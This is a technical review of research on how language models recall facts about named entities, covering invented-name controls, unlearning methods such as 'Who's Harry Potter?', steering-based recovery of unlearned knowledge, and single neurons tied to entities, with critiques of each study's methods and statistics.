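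### How far internal states reveal a guess

The four patterns are distinct enough for a small neural network trained on causal tracing results to recognise. It assigned 73–78% of examples to the right scenario, depending on the model, where chance would be 25%. But this doesn't establish that it can tell recall from guessing, because the exact fact recall examples all name fairly well-known entities, while the heuristics recall examples all name invented ones. Since a model's internal signals differ for familiar and unfamiliar names, the network could be detecting familiarity. The patterns also changed with the probability of the answer, with the final token mattering more in low-probability examples, even within a scenario.

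A better comparison would use right and wrong answers about equally familiar entities. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They put 12,293 questions to LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, then sorted the wrong answers by how much the model's output changed when they blocked attention to the entity's name. They called an error "associated" if the change exceeded the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. For example, saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago might be an associated error. LLaMA made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

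Inside the model, associated errors look much like correct answers. Cheang and colleagues tested several detectors that use hidden states or the model's confidence, and measured the probability that a detector ranks a random correct answer above a random error (0.5 is chance). For LLaMA, this was 0.86–0.93 with unassociated errors but 0.48–0.69 with associated ones. Some similarity is inevitable because they selected the errors by blocking attention. However, corrupting the hidden states at the name and at the final token also had similar effects on associated errors and correct answers.

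Popularity doesn't separate correct answers from associated errors either. From the least to the most popular third of entities, the share of correct answers rose from 5% to 52%, and the share of associated errors rose from 1% to 14%. This weakens PrISM's category of exact fact recall, because a correct answer that came from a loose association would also pass its tests for confidence, popularity and shortcuts. For example, a model might give a person's correct birthplace only because it has often seen the person and the city together.

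### Invented names as controls

Invented names allow a more direct test of what the model knows about one entity. If the model completes "was born in" with "Sweden" as confidently for several invented Swedish names as for Astrid Lindgren, then that answer is no evidence that it has stored her birthplace. The invented names should suggest the same language, gender and region as the real one, and should not belong to anyone the model has facts about.

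Saynova and colleagues used an online name generator for their examples of heuristics recall. For people, they generated 1,000 fantasy names and 200 each in German, Korean, Russian, French and Japanese styles, then removed any that matched an entry in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. This check finds only exact matches, and some of the remaining names resembled those of real people. GPT-2 XL associated "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy and "Roch Chagnon" with anthropology, probably because of the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. It placed "Adolphe Trudeau" in Quebec. Saynova and colleagues left these predictions out of the final dataset, along with the rest of the 1,771 confident predictions about invented entities in which the filters had found no shortcut.

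Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026), in *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, use a stricter check. They asked ChatGPT-5.2 for artificial names and searched for each one with Infini-gram, a tool that counts how often a sequence of words occurs in very large text collections. They kept only names that never occur in these collections. This comes closer to measuring whether a name was in a model's training data, since a person can be absent from Wikidata and still appear on many web pages. However, the collections may not contain all of a particular model's training data, and a full name that never occurs can still include a famous surname.

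The invented names in this study belong to bystanders, not to the entities being asked about, which limits what the study shows about guessing. In one prompt, someone travels to a country on business and needs to know which official language to use on local paperwork. The answer depends on the country, so the traveller's name should make no difference. Liu and colleagues tested nine models on 1,742 facts in five languages and found no consistent change when they replaced invented names with common real ones. In English prompts, switching between English, Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese names changed a model's overall accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points.

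This is reassuring for anyone using a neutral name in a prompt, but it doesn't show that models ignore names when the question is about the named person. The indirect wording had a larger effect. When the question came through such a story, the smallest LLaMA model's accuracy on people's native languages fell from 93.8% to 79.2%. A control with an invented name therefore needs the same wording as the original prompt.

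Avoiding resemblance to real people can also weaken the cue a name gives about nationality. A name suggests a nationality because real people of that nationality have it. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) uses this connection by prompting a model to recall famous people with the same name and taking a vote on their nationalities, instead of asking directly where the name comes from. For "Tanaka", the model might recall Kakuei Tanaka and Shozo Tanaka, both Japanese. The method shows that facts about namesakes can supply the cue, but not that models use those facts without such prompting. "Serok Nuvrome" has no obvious namesakes, but it doesn't clearly suggest a country either, so it would be a poor match for Lindgren. Using several invented names with different common surnames reduces the influence of any one famous person while keeping the regional cue.

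### Whether a name-based guess counts as knowledge

One could object that a name-based guess is also a form of knowledge. People with Italian-sounding names often speak Italian, and the model learned this from its training data. A person who had never heard of Ceccaldi could reasonably guess that he was Italian.

The guess does reflect knowledge about names, but nothing specific to the actor, because the model would give the same answer for anyone called Ceccaldi. The two kinds of knowledge also lead to different errors. A model that relies on names will be wrong about people with misleading names, and will answer confidently about people who don't exist. If it has stored the facts instead, it will get the first group right and have nothing to recall about the second.

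Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, control how reliable names are. They generated profiles of 20,000 fictional people and trained small models on half of them. With probability ρ, a person's surname determines an attribute such as birth city, and otherwise the attribute is random. If an attribute has K possible values, a model that goes only by surname is right about strangers with probability

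ρ + (1 − ρ) / K

With ρ = 0.9 and K = 100, for example, this is 0.901, so overall accuracy hardly distinguishes such a model from one that has memorised everybody. But among people whose attribute doesn't match their surname, the first model is always wrong and the second is always right.

Measuring a model's confidence can't replace examining these exceptions. As ρ rose, methods for detecting false answers became much less accurate, including those that use the model's hidden states. Wang and colleagues also trained models to answer "I don't know" about people who weren't in the training data. At higher ρ, the models refused less often, and their accuracy on people from the training data also fell. Models with a billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million.

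Larger models have a similar problem on real questions. When the entities in a question and its answer often appear in the same Wikipedia articles, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 give wrong answers more confidently and more consistently. Appearing in the same articles is only a rough proxy for a misleading association, and it isn't specific to names. But the result is evidence against treating consistency as a sign of recall, and it explains why PrISM needs its other tests.

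A model that overrides information in the prompt may likewise be recalling a fact or guessing from a name. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) gives an example of each. When the prompt states that George Washington lived in India, Llama-3-70B relies on the fact and answers that he lived in the United States. When the prompt states that Li Wei lives in Russia, Mistral-7B follows the cultural association of the name instead.

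Misleading names and invented names are most useful together, because a model may have stored a fact too weakly for it to override what the name suggests. The following scores are hypothetical.

| Name in the prompt | Score for "Italian" | Score for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Ceccaldi | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Daniel with an invented Italian surname | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Difference | −0.2 | 2.0 |

Ceccaldi's name raises the score for "French" by 2.0 more than a similar name does, even though the model answers "Italian" for both names and an accuracy test would find no knowledge of him. Both names include "Daniel" because the first name alone might suggest French. The difference is evidence of something specific to Ceccaldi, though it could be an association with French films rather than the stored fact that he spoke French.

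## Replacing names with generic ones to test for erased knowledge

A model's predictions on a prompt with a replaced name can also approximate those of a model that never learned about the entity. Researchers need this approximation when they study unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it no longer shows knowledge of a chosen subject, such as a copyrighted book or a private person. Ideally the altered model would match one trained from scratch without that subject, but retraining a large model costs too much. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, looked at what the original model predicts when the names in a text are generic, then trained it to make the same predictions when the names are real. Later researchers used similar replacements to check whether the knowledge was gone.

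### Generic counterparts in "Who's Harry Potter?"

Eldan and Russinovich wanted the chat version of Llama 2 7B to forget the Harry Potter novels. The obvious method, training the model on the books with the objective reversed so that it learns to avoid the correct next word, has two problems. In "Harry Potter went up to him and said, 'Hello. My name is", penalising "Harry" would mostly damage the model's grasp of the phrase "my name is". After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", lowering the probability of "Ron" would only make "Hermione" the top answer.

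They therefore looked for what they call the generic prediction, the word that a model without the books would have chosen. One way to estimate it uses a "reinforced" model, which is the same model after further training on the books and on synthetic texts about them. This model turns to Harry Potter even after neutral prompts, completing "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione. A word whose score rises with the extra training is probably specific to the books, so Eldan and Russinovich lower it:

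generic score = baseline score − α × max(0, reinforced score − baseline score)

They set α to 5. Suppose, with invented figures, that the extra training raises the score of "magic" as the next word after "Harry Potter studies" from 6 to 7 and lowers that of "law" from 4 to 3. The generic scores are then 6 − 5 × 1 = 1 for "magic" and 4 for "law". Without the max, "law" would get 4 + 5 = 9 only because the reinforced model gives it a lower score.

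This estimate fails when the original model is already almost certain of an answer, because extra training then changes little. The second estimate replaces the names. Eldan and Russinovich gave GPT-4 random passages and asked it to list expressions distinctive of the books, each with a generic alternative. The resulting dictionary has about 1,500 entries, including "Jon" for "Harry", "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". The original model's predictions on the translated text then take the place of the baseline:

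generic score = score on translated text − α × max(0, reinforced score on original text − score on translated text)

The model finally trains on the original text, with the highest-scoring generic word as the target at each position.

Eldan and Russinovich want to remove the link between Harry Potter and things like magic or Hogwarts, so they give the model text with the real names and train it to continue with generic words. They reject the seemingly simpler option of giving the token "Harry" the input vector of "Jon", because the whole story would remain in the model under another name, and anyone could recover it by swapping the same tokens in the prompt and translating the answer back.

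This mixture of real and generic names causes inconsistencies within a passage. If the passage reads "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", the model would learn to have Harry introduce himself as Jon. Eldan and Russinovich saw such inconsistent completions, so they left repeated appearances of a term out of the training and lowered the scores of replacements for terms that had already appeared.

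After 120 training steps, the probability of "magic" following "Harry Potter studies" had dropped from 22% to zero. A score for familiarity with the books, based on 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while accuracy on seven general benchmarks fell by less than three percentage points. Using the dictionary alone could lower familiarity just as far but reduced benchmark accuracy more. The model still showed some knowledge of the books, however. It included Hogwarts in a list of fictional schools, and *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) reports that it answered some questions about the books correctly.

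The translated text, used as a generic prompt, removes less information than masking a name does. "Mystic Academy" and "magic servants" (for "house-elves") still suggest a fantasy novel, so the predictions approximate those of a reader who recognises the genre but not the story. This is the right baseline for facts about Harry Potter. However, GPT-4 chooses the replacements, and its knowledge of the books could make them fit unusually well.

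### Stored knowledge as a confounder

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, explain the method in terms of cause and effect. Their example is the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach and the text "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in 1819 in the town of", which continues with "Rantzau". The facts about Wattenbach influence both the text, which mentions 1819, and the answer. In statistics, such a common cause is a confounder, and one can remove its influence by averaging over the values it might have had:

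P(answer | do(text)) = sum over e of P(answer | text, e) × P(e)

Each e is one possible set of facts about Wattenbach, such as a birth in New York in 1923. "do(text)" means that the text is fixed from outside and therefore gives no clue to the facts. A trained model can supply only the predictions that go with the real facts, so Liu and colleagues borrow the others from other people:

1. Replace Wattenbach's name with someone else's.
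2. Record the model's predictions, with an instruction to use what it knows about that other person.
3. Wherever the replacement's name appears in the predictions, change it back to Wattenbach's.
4. Repeat this for 20 names and average the predictions.

In this framework, "Who's Harry Potter?" is the special case with a single replacement and no step 3. Without step 3, a model can answer about the replacement instead of the person in the question. When Liu and colleagues replaced the actress Dany Robin with Donald Trump, the trained model answered a question about her birth name with "Donald Trump's birth name is Donald John Trump".

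Averaging over several names also affects what kind of ignorance the baseline represents. With 20 names, the trained model answered more than 90% of the questions about the people it was meant to forget by saying that it had no information. A model without the knowledge behaves somewhat differently. Liu and colleagues also used TOFU, a set of questions about fictitious authors, which researchers first teach to a model and then try to remove. This let them compare their trained model with one retrained without those authors. The version with one replacement name came closer to the retrained model, because averaging spreads probability evenly over many answers, while the retrained model often gives one answer a much higher probability than the others.

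Only six of the 20 replacement names look German, so for Wattenbach the average would remove much of what his name suggests along with what the model has stored about him. A baseline with a poorly matched invented name would have the same problem. Liu and colleagues chose replacements for book titles more carefully. They replaced "Shale Stories" with titles such as "Slate Tales", so that the model could still infer the topic.

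### Suppressed and absent knowledge

When an unlearned model fails to name Harry Potter's best friend, the knowledge may be absent from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Or the knowledge may be suppressed, still held in the parameters but no longer expressed. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a reason to expect suppression. The last part of a model, which turns hidden states into words, can become insensitive to a subject while earlier layers still represent it.

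*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it out without changing the parameters, and as erased otherwise. By this definition, two common unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, erase knowledge, and the paper's internal measure of knowledge falls to its level for things the model never knew. But a little further training can restore some of what these methods removed, so knowledge that counts as erased may still leave traces in the parameters.

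### The anonymised contrast

Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering*, use generic replacements to look for traces of erased knowledge in a model's hidden states. For each question, they write several anonymised versions that replace the names of people, places and creatures from the unlearned subject. For example, "Who is Harry Potter's best male friend?" might become "Who is Jon Carter's best male friend?" GPT-4 supplied 5 to 25 replacements for each name, and a question with several names has a version for every combination of replacements.

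The baseline for the contrast vector is the average over the N anonymised versions, taken at the point where the answer is about to begin:

d = h(original question) − (1/N) × [h(version 1) + … + h(version N)]

Seyitoğlu and colleagues then steered the unlearned model with this vector and measured whether correct answers became more frequent. They tried it on three kinds of unlearning:

| Unlearned model | Questions | Effect of adding the vector |
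|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 after "Who's Harry Potter?" | 62 about the novels | Correct answers more frequent for many questions |
| Phi-1.5 after unlearning TOFU authors | 40 about two fictitious authors | Correct answers equally or less frequent for almost all questions |
| GPT-2 XL after ROME | 20 about single facts, such as a person's nationality | False answer weakened, true answer not recovered |

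ROME is the editing method that Meng and colleagues introduced together with causal tracing, and it replaces one fact with another.

For Harry Potter, Seyitoğlu and colleagues chose questions that the original Llama 2 answers easily, so that wrong answers would be due to unlearning. They collected many answers to each question and scored each answer by the frequency of its most common word. The probability that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one was 0.98 in the original model and 0.75 in the unlearned one, where 0.5 is chance. Adding the vector to the unlearned model's hidden states raised it to 0.92. These figures measure how well repetition identifies correct answers, not how many questions the model gets right. The 0.75 also means that the unlearned model was revealing some of its knowledge even without the vector.

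Seyitoğlu and colleagues show two examples from the ROME test, the mother tongue of Go Hyeon-jeong and the citizenship of Tapio Kantanen. In both, the true answer was among the 40 most probable words, which they attribute to the names hinting at Korean and Finnish rather than to any knowledge of the two people.

They suggest that the method works for Harry Potter because the subject is broad. He is connected to Ron in many ways, through shared adventures, articles and films, whereas the model learned a TOFU author's birthplace from a simple sentence. This is plausible, but the three tests also differ in the model, the unlearning method and the questions, so they can't show that breadth is the reason. The negative result for TOFU also doesn't show that the facts are gone, because they may still be in the parameters without lying in the direction of this vector.

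### Whether contrast vectors agree with one another

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, use the same contrast without asking the model to answer anything. They propose that when a model knows a subject, the contrast vectors for different questions about it point in similar directions, and that for an unknown subject they scatter. Their procedure for measuring this is as follows:

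1. Join each question to its correct answer and make one anonymised copy of the whole text.
2. At one layer, average the hidden states over the tokens of each text and subtract the anonymised average from the original.
3. Divide the resulting vectors into ten batches, average each batch and rescale it to length 1.
4. Take the average squared distance between the ten batch vectors.

For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine, where the cosine measures how closely their directions match. The squared distance is 0 if the directions are identical and 2 if they are unrelated.

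Peleg and colleagues compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 about TOFU's fictitious authors, in ten models that had never trained on TOFU. The distance was smaller for Harry Potter in all ten models. In Llama 3 8B, it was 0.42 for Harry Potter and 1.27 for the fictitious authors, but in Qwen2.5-14B the values were nearly equal (1.12 and 1.15).

The strength of the effect also depends heavily on the analysis. Using the measure that best separates the two subjects, a variant based on squared cosines, Peleg and colleagues find a gap between known and unknown of 21.5 standard deviations when they choose the layer that maximises it. The gap is 1.65 standard deviations at a fixed layer four-fifths of the way through the model, and 0.49, which is not statistically significant, in their check of different batch sizes.

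A more serious problem is that the two sets of questions differ in other ways besides whether the model knows the subject. All the Harry Potter questions are about one fictional world, and every "Harry Potter" becomes "Alex Ryden". The TOFU questions come from a set about 200 authors, and each author gets a different replacement. Repeating one substitution can make vectors agree even if the model knows nothing about either name.

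Suppose, with invented figures, that swapping one name for another always adds the same vector of length 1, and that each question also adds random variation with a squared length of 4. Averaging over ten questions reduces the squared length of the variation to 0.4. Two such averages have a cosine of about 1 / 1.4 = 0.71, so their squared distance after scaling to unit length is 2 − 1.43 = 0.57. If every question uses a different and unrelated substitution, the squared distance is about 2. This example reproduces the gap between "known" and "unknown" without any stored facts.

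Peleg and colleagues repeated the comparison with *Star Wars* in place of Harry Potter and again found a difference, but *Star Wars* is also a single fictional world. A better test would compare many famous authors with many invented ones. The texts also contain the correct answers, so part of each vector reflects words in the input rather than facts the model retrieved.

They next applied five unlearning methods to three models, with Harry Potter, *Star Wars* and Shakespeare as the subjects to unlearn. The table gives the average squared distance for Llama 3 8B before and after two of the methods. Gradient ascent is the reversed objective that Eldan and Russinovich rejected, and RMU pushes the hidden states of texts about the subject in a random direction.

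| Llama 3 8B | Harry Potter | *Star Wars* | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.594 | 0.529 | 0.416 |
| After gradient ascent | 0.534 | 0.797 | 0.750 |
| After RMU | 0.595 | 0.538 | 0.416 |

After gradient ascent, the model's answers no longer overlapped at all with the correct ones, but the Harry Potter vectors agreed slightly more than before. Peleg and colleagues take this as a sign of suppression. For the other two subjects, though, the vectors scattered considerably. They also write that RMU changes the vectors more noticeably than methods that act on the output, but the table does not support this claim for this model. RMU may have had little effect here, since the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones hardly changed either. The check for successful unlearning can't show whether it did, because it requires an overlap below 0.10, and five of the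 nine combinations of model and subject were below that before unlearning.

Peleg and colleagues compared the scatter with the results of four tests that try to recover the knowledge. In one test, more scatter went with less recovery (a rank correlation of −0.51). In two others, higher values on related measures of scatter went with more recovery (0.45 and 0.48), and the fourth showed no reliable relationship. Scatter therefore can't serve as a general sign that knowledge is suppressed. Even the negative correlation is hard to interpret, because that test recovered almost nothing. Its gain over the unlearned model's ordinary accuracy never exceeded two questions in 25.

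Two of the other tests gave odd results. One gave a score of zero for every unmodified model, although these models should have the most knowledge to recover. The other, which adds an anonymised contrast vector, gave the chance score of 0.5 for eight of the nine models unlearned by gradient ascent, and their answers contained no correct words. Liu and colleagues found that gradient ascent often reduces a model's answers to gibberish, so a chance score may mean that the model is broken rather than that the knowledge was erased.

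### Where a recovered answer comes from

Seyitoğlu and colleagues' result for Harry Potter remains the clearest sign of surviving knowledge, but it has two possible explanations. The unlearned model may still store the fact that Ron is Harry's best friend, and the vector may make it accessible again. Alternatively, the vector may only push the model towards the topic of Harry Potter, since it contains whatever distinguishes a question about Harry Potter from one about Jon Carter, including the name, the genre and the fictional world. The model might then say "Ron" only because the word is common in that topic.

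If the vector comes from the unlearned model, it can't bring in facts from outside. An answer based only on the topic would still show that some link between Harry Potter and Ron had survived, and Eldan and Russinovich set out to remove such links, but it would not show that the particular fact had survived. One way to test for the fact is to check whether the vector raises the probability of "Ron" more than that of other names from the books, such as "Draco", and whether a vector from an unrelated Harry Potter question works equally well.

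The deciding control for erasure is a model that never trained on the subject. One would ask it the same questions, build its contrast vectors the same way and measure the same change. Suppose, with invented figures, that the vector raises the share of "Ron" from 5% to 40% in the unlearned model. If the share rises from 1% to 36% in the model that never saw the books, the increase is 35 points in both models and is no evidence of remaining knowledge. If it rises only from 1% to 3%, 33 of the 35 points depend on having trained on the books. General controls for steering, such as adding a random vector, can't replace this comparison because they contain no information about the topic.

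Peleg and colleagues write that such a model is too expensive to train for real subjects, so they use invented authors as their unknown subject. TOFU allows a closer comparison because researchers can ask about the same authors in a model that has trained on them and in one that has not. But the vector failed to bring back any answers on TOFU, so there was no recovery to explain.

For Harry Potter, the original Phi-1.5 may be a suitable model for comparison. It is a small model trained only on synthetic text, which may mention the books but does not include them. Eldan and Russinovich trained Phi-1.5 on the books and then applied their unlearning method to it. Comparing the original with the unlearned version would keep the questions and the type of model the same. They also applied the method to Llama 2, and Seyitoğlu and colleagues tested only that version.

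## Searching for neurons that respond to one entity

A contrast vector records the differences between two prompts across thousands of numbers. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona and colleagues make a similar comparison for each neuron separately. They look for a neuron that responds strongly and consistently to prompts naming a particular entity, such as Barack Obama, relative to its activity on generic prompts. They call it an entity cell, after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. They claim that this neuron gives later parts of the network access to what the model knows about Obama, not that it contains all of that knowledge.

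### Knowledge neurons

Researchers had already looked for neurons behind single facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, gave BERT-base sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. They scored each MLP neuron at the blank by raising its activation from zero to its usual value w and adding up the changes in P, the probability of the correct answer:

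attribution = w × ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα = P(w) − P(0)

For a single neuron, the integral equals how much the answer's probability falls when the neuron's activation is set to zero. Dai and colleagues approximated it in 20 steps. They then kept only the neurons that scored highly for most paraphrases of the same fact, which left about four per fact, mostly in the top layers.

Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. The first result is partly circular, because the score selects neurons whose removal lowers that probability. Sentences collected from the web provide more independent evidence. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 in sentences that originally contained both the entity and the answer, with the answer masked, 0.019 in sentences chosen only for containing the entity, and −0.018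 in random sentences.

Dai and colleagues also tried selecting neurons by activation alone. Setting those neurons to zero lowered the probability by only 1.47%, and doubling their activations also lowered it, by 1.27%. The neurons were nearly as active in random sentences, where their activation averaged 2.244, as in sentences with the fact, where it averaged 2.472. Two facts about different relations shared an average of 1.92 of these neurons, compared with 0.09 under the attribution method.

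Unlike knowledge neurons, entity cells are tied to an entity rather than a single fact, and researchers look for them at the entity's name instead of at the answer. Yona and colleagues' search also ranks neurons by activation without measuring their effect on the answer. But it first subtracts each neuron's activity on generic prompts, which should exclude neurons that are active whatever the prompt.

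### How the search works

For each entity, the search takes four steps:

1. Run the model on 399 generic fragments of statements, and record the mean and standard deviation (sd) of each neuron's activation.
2. Run it on prompts of the form "The [attribute] of [entity]", such as "The origin of Barack Obama", and record each neuron's activation a at the last name token.
3. Express each activation as a number of standard deviations above the generic mean: z = (a − mean) / sd.
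4. Score each neuron by S = (mean of z)² / (sd of z), and take the neuron with the highest score.

A neuron scores highly if its response is strong, which makes the numerator large, and consistent, which makes the denominator small. Because the mean is squared, a neuron that is consistently far below its generic average also scores highly.

The appendix lists 100 attributes for the template, including "origin", "budget" and "market share", but gives the number of prompts per entity as two. Two prompts are too few to measure consistency, as these invented values show:

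| | z on prompt 1 | z on prompt 2 | (mean of z)² | sd of z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 3.00 | 3.01 | 9.03 | 0.005 | about 1,800 |
| Neuron B | 20 | 24 | 484 | 2 | 242 |

Neuron B responds about seven times as strongly, but neuron A scores higher because its two values happen to be close. Yona and colleagues add a constant to the denominator, but their value of 10⁻⁶ does little more than prevent division by zero. With a constant of 1, the scores would be about 9 for neuron A and 161 for neuron B.

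Near-matches like neuron A's will often occur by chance because Qwen2.5-7B, the main model in the study, has about 530,000 MLP neurons. If every z were an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, roughly 165 neurons would score above 1,800 on two prompts. Real activations aren't independent, and the experiments below show that the search often finds a neuron that matters, but a high score alone is weak evidence.

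Yona and colleagues applied the search to 200 entities from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places, films and other subjects. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the top neurons were in layers 0–5 of 28. The two exceptions were the top neurons for *Power* (layer 22) and *Saw* (layer 27), titles that are also everyday words.

Yona and colleagues point out that the model's architecture doesn't force this pattern, but their score may contribute to it. In an early layer, the name's last token contains little information from the words before the name. A neuron there responds almost identically to "The origin of Barack Obama" and "The budget of Barack Obama", which makes the score's denominator small. Models also assemble names from their tokens in early layers, so the pattern may be partly real. The score can't fully explain the pattern, since the neurons it selected in four models from other families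 were generally deeper and more spread out.

### Suppressing and activating the neuron

To test whether a neuron matters for recall, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by numbers from 1 down to −3. When they did this to Obama's neuron, number 10,941 in layer 2, recall fell to 0.123 for Obama and stayed at 0.996 for Donald Trump, the control. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed automated checks of the effect of ablation, whether the model still worked, and whether the neuron was in an early layer. None of the 16 neurons in layer 0 passed.

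Multiplying the neuron's activation by −3 makes it write three times its usual vector in the opposite direction, which could disrupt recall even if the model can normally do without the neuron. Setting the activation to zero is a better test of whether the model needs the neuron, because it only removes the neuron's contribution.

The opposite experiment activates the neuron when the prompt doesn't contain the name. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X". At the position of X, in the layer of the entity's neuron, they set all neurons to their average activation over many entities. They then changed only the entity's own neuron:

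new activation = average + α × (activation for the entity − average)

The difference in brackets is a contrast with an average entity as the baseline, limited to one neuron and amplified by α. (To transfer an entity between questions, Chen and colleagues use changes in the whole hidden state.)

The test used 109 questions that the model answers correctly when given the entity's name. With the right neuron activated, the model answered 63.3% of them correctly by pass@5, a lenient measure that allows five candidate answers. Two controls each scored 1.8%. The first left every neuron at its average, to test whether it is enough for X to look like some unspecified entity. The second activated another entity's neuron, to test whether activating any neuron strongly would work. The low scores also show that the wording of the questions rarely gives away the answer.

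However, Yona and colleagues used whichever of nine α values from 1 to 200 worked best for each entity, and they acknowledge that this may make the result too optimistic. This selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because nine independent attempts with a 1.8% chance each would succeed at least once in only about 15% of cases. The success rate with α fixed in advance is still unknown.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered models towards concepts such as Paris and Einstein. They chose the layer and strength on some of the concepts and measured the effect on the others. Using one fixed setting for every model would have been unreliable. As the strength increased, the effect first grew and then shrank because the output deteriorated. At a layer and strength chosen by hand, the share of concepts that passed their tests varied erratically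 between 25% and 88% across five sizes of Qwen3. A fixed α could therefore understate the effect of entity cells, while choosing the best α for each entity overstates it. Choosing α on half of the entities and testing it on the other half would avoid both problems.

### How often it works, and in which models

Activating a single neuron worked for 74 of the 131 entities that had passed the ablation checks, or 37% of the original 200, so Yona and colleagues' statement that one neuron is enough "for most entities" applies only after filtering. They count an entity as a success if the answer's probability reaches at least 30% of what it is when the prompt contains the name, and is also clearly higher than it is without the injection or with the wrong neuron. Because the 30% threshold is relative, a probability of 0.006 can be enough if the model gives the right answer a probability of only 0.02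 after reading the name.

The next table uses the same standard, with the top five neurons activated together.

| Model | Passed the ablation checks | Injection also worked | Share of all 200 entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | 37.5% |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 11.5% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |

OLMo-7B has the best results outside the Qwen family, but ablating a neuron in it also harmed recall for the control entity. Yona and colleagues suggest that the differences between families may come from training data, but they did not test this.

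The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B has the same top neuron as the original for 190 of the 200 entities. Instruction tuning therefore leaves these neurons largely in place, but the two versions are too closely related for this to count as independent confirmation. In Qwen3-8B, a separately trained model, only 42 entities passed the combined filter for ablation and injection. The test with Obama and Trump was noisier in that model, so Yona and colleagues illustrate ablation with London and Paris. Because they chose this pair for its cleaner separation, it is weak evidence of how selective the neurons usually are.

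No independent replication seems to have appeared since the paper came out in April 2026. So far, the finding of entity cells is well supported in one model and partly supported in a few others.

### What the generic prompts leave in

Yona and colleagues describe their 399 baseline prompts as not specific to any entity, yet their example is "The Eiffel Tower is located in". A single prompt that names an entity hardly affects a neuron's mean activation, but it can greatly affect the standard deviation. If a neuron is inactive on 398 prompts and responds to the remaining one as strongly as it does to its own entity, its z is √398, or about 20, however strong the response is. A neuron that is nearly inactive on all 399 can have a far higher z. Entities mentioned in the baseline may therefore be at a disadvantage.

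How much this matters depends on where the search reads the activations, which also creates a more serious problem with the baseline. The baseline activity comes from the last token of each prompt, which is "in" for the Eiffel Tower example, while the entity's activity comes from the last token of its name. The z values therefore compare a name with whatever word ends a fragment, often a preposition, so they reflect much more than stored facts.

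A neuron that responds to all names would get a high z for Obama under this baseline, and the score doesn't penalise it for also responding to Trump. Such general neurons rarely rank first, since the 200 entities have 197 different top neurons. But the mismatch also favours neurons that detect a particular word, and these would differ between entities too. A neuron for the word "Obama" would barely activate at "in", so its standard deviation on the baseline would be small and its z for Obama very large.

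A closer baseline would put other names into the same template, such as "The origin of Angela Merkel", and read the activations at the last token of each name. This would cancel the effects of position and wording, and much of the effect of category if all the names were of people. Yona and colleagues already average over entities when they activate a neuron, so they could use a similar baseline to find it.

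### The person or the word

A neuron that responds to "Barack Obama" may be responding to the person or only to the word "Obama". Yona and colleagues argue that entity cells encode identity, because different forms of a name often lead to the same neuron. Most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" do, as do "FBI" and its full form, and "Paris" in several scripts. The last two examples are more convincing because the forms end in different tokens, so a neuron tied to one token couldn't respond to all of them. But these examples cover only three entities, and in the four models from other families, alternative forms led to exactly the same neuron in just 30–50% of attempts.

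The appendix also contains evidence for the other view. It lists the top neuron in Qwen2.5-7B for all 200 entities, including four pairs whose names end in the same word:

| Pair | Top neurons |
|---|---|
| Madrid and Atlético de Madrid | Same neuron, layer 2 |
| Troy and Helen of Troy | Same neuron, layer 2 |
| Japan and Empire of Japan | Same neuron, layer 1 |
| Mexico and New Mexico | Different neurons, layers 1 and 4 |

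No other entities in the list share a neuron. Japan and the Empire of Japan are arguably the same country at different times, but Madrid is a city and Atlético de Madrid a football club, and Helen of Troy is a woman in Greek myth. All three shared neurons would make sense if they respond to the last token of a name. New Mexico is the exception because it doesn't share Mexico's neuron, which suggests that the earlier words of a name can make a difference. Its neuron is three layers deeper than Mexico's, as one would expect if combining "New" with "Mexico" takes a few layers.

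For most of the entities, the search can't distinguish neurons that respond to a word from neurons that respond to the thing it names, because more than half of the 200 names are single words. These include the names of the films *Up*, *Cars* and *Seven*, whose neurons all passed the ablation checks. In a prompt such as "The origin of Up", only the capital letter indicates the film.

Ablation and injection also can't rule out that a neuron only detects the word "Obama", because such a neuron could produce the same results. Suppressing it would leave later layers with less information about which name the prompt contains, which they need to retrieve facts about Obama. Activating it at X would have much the same effect as writing the name there.

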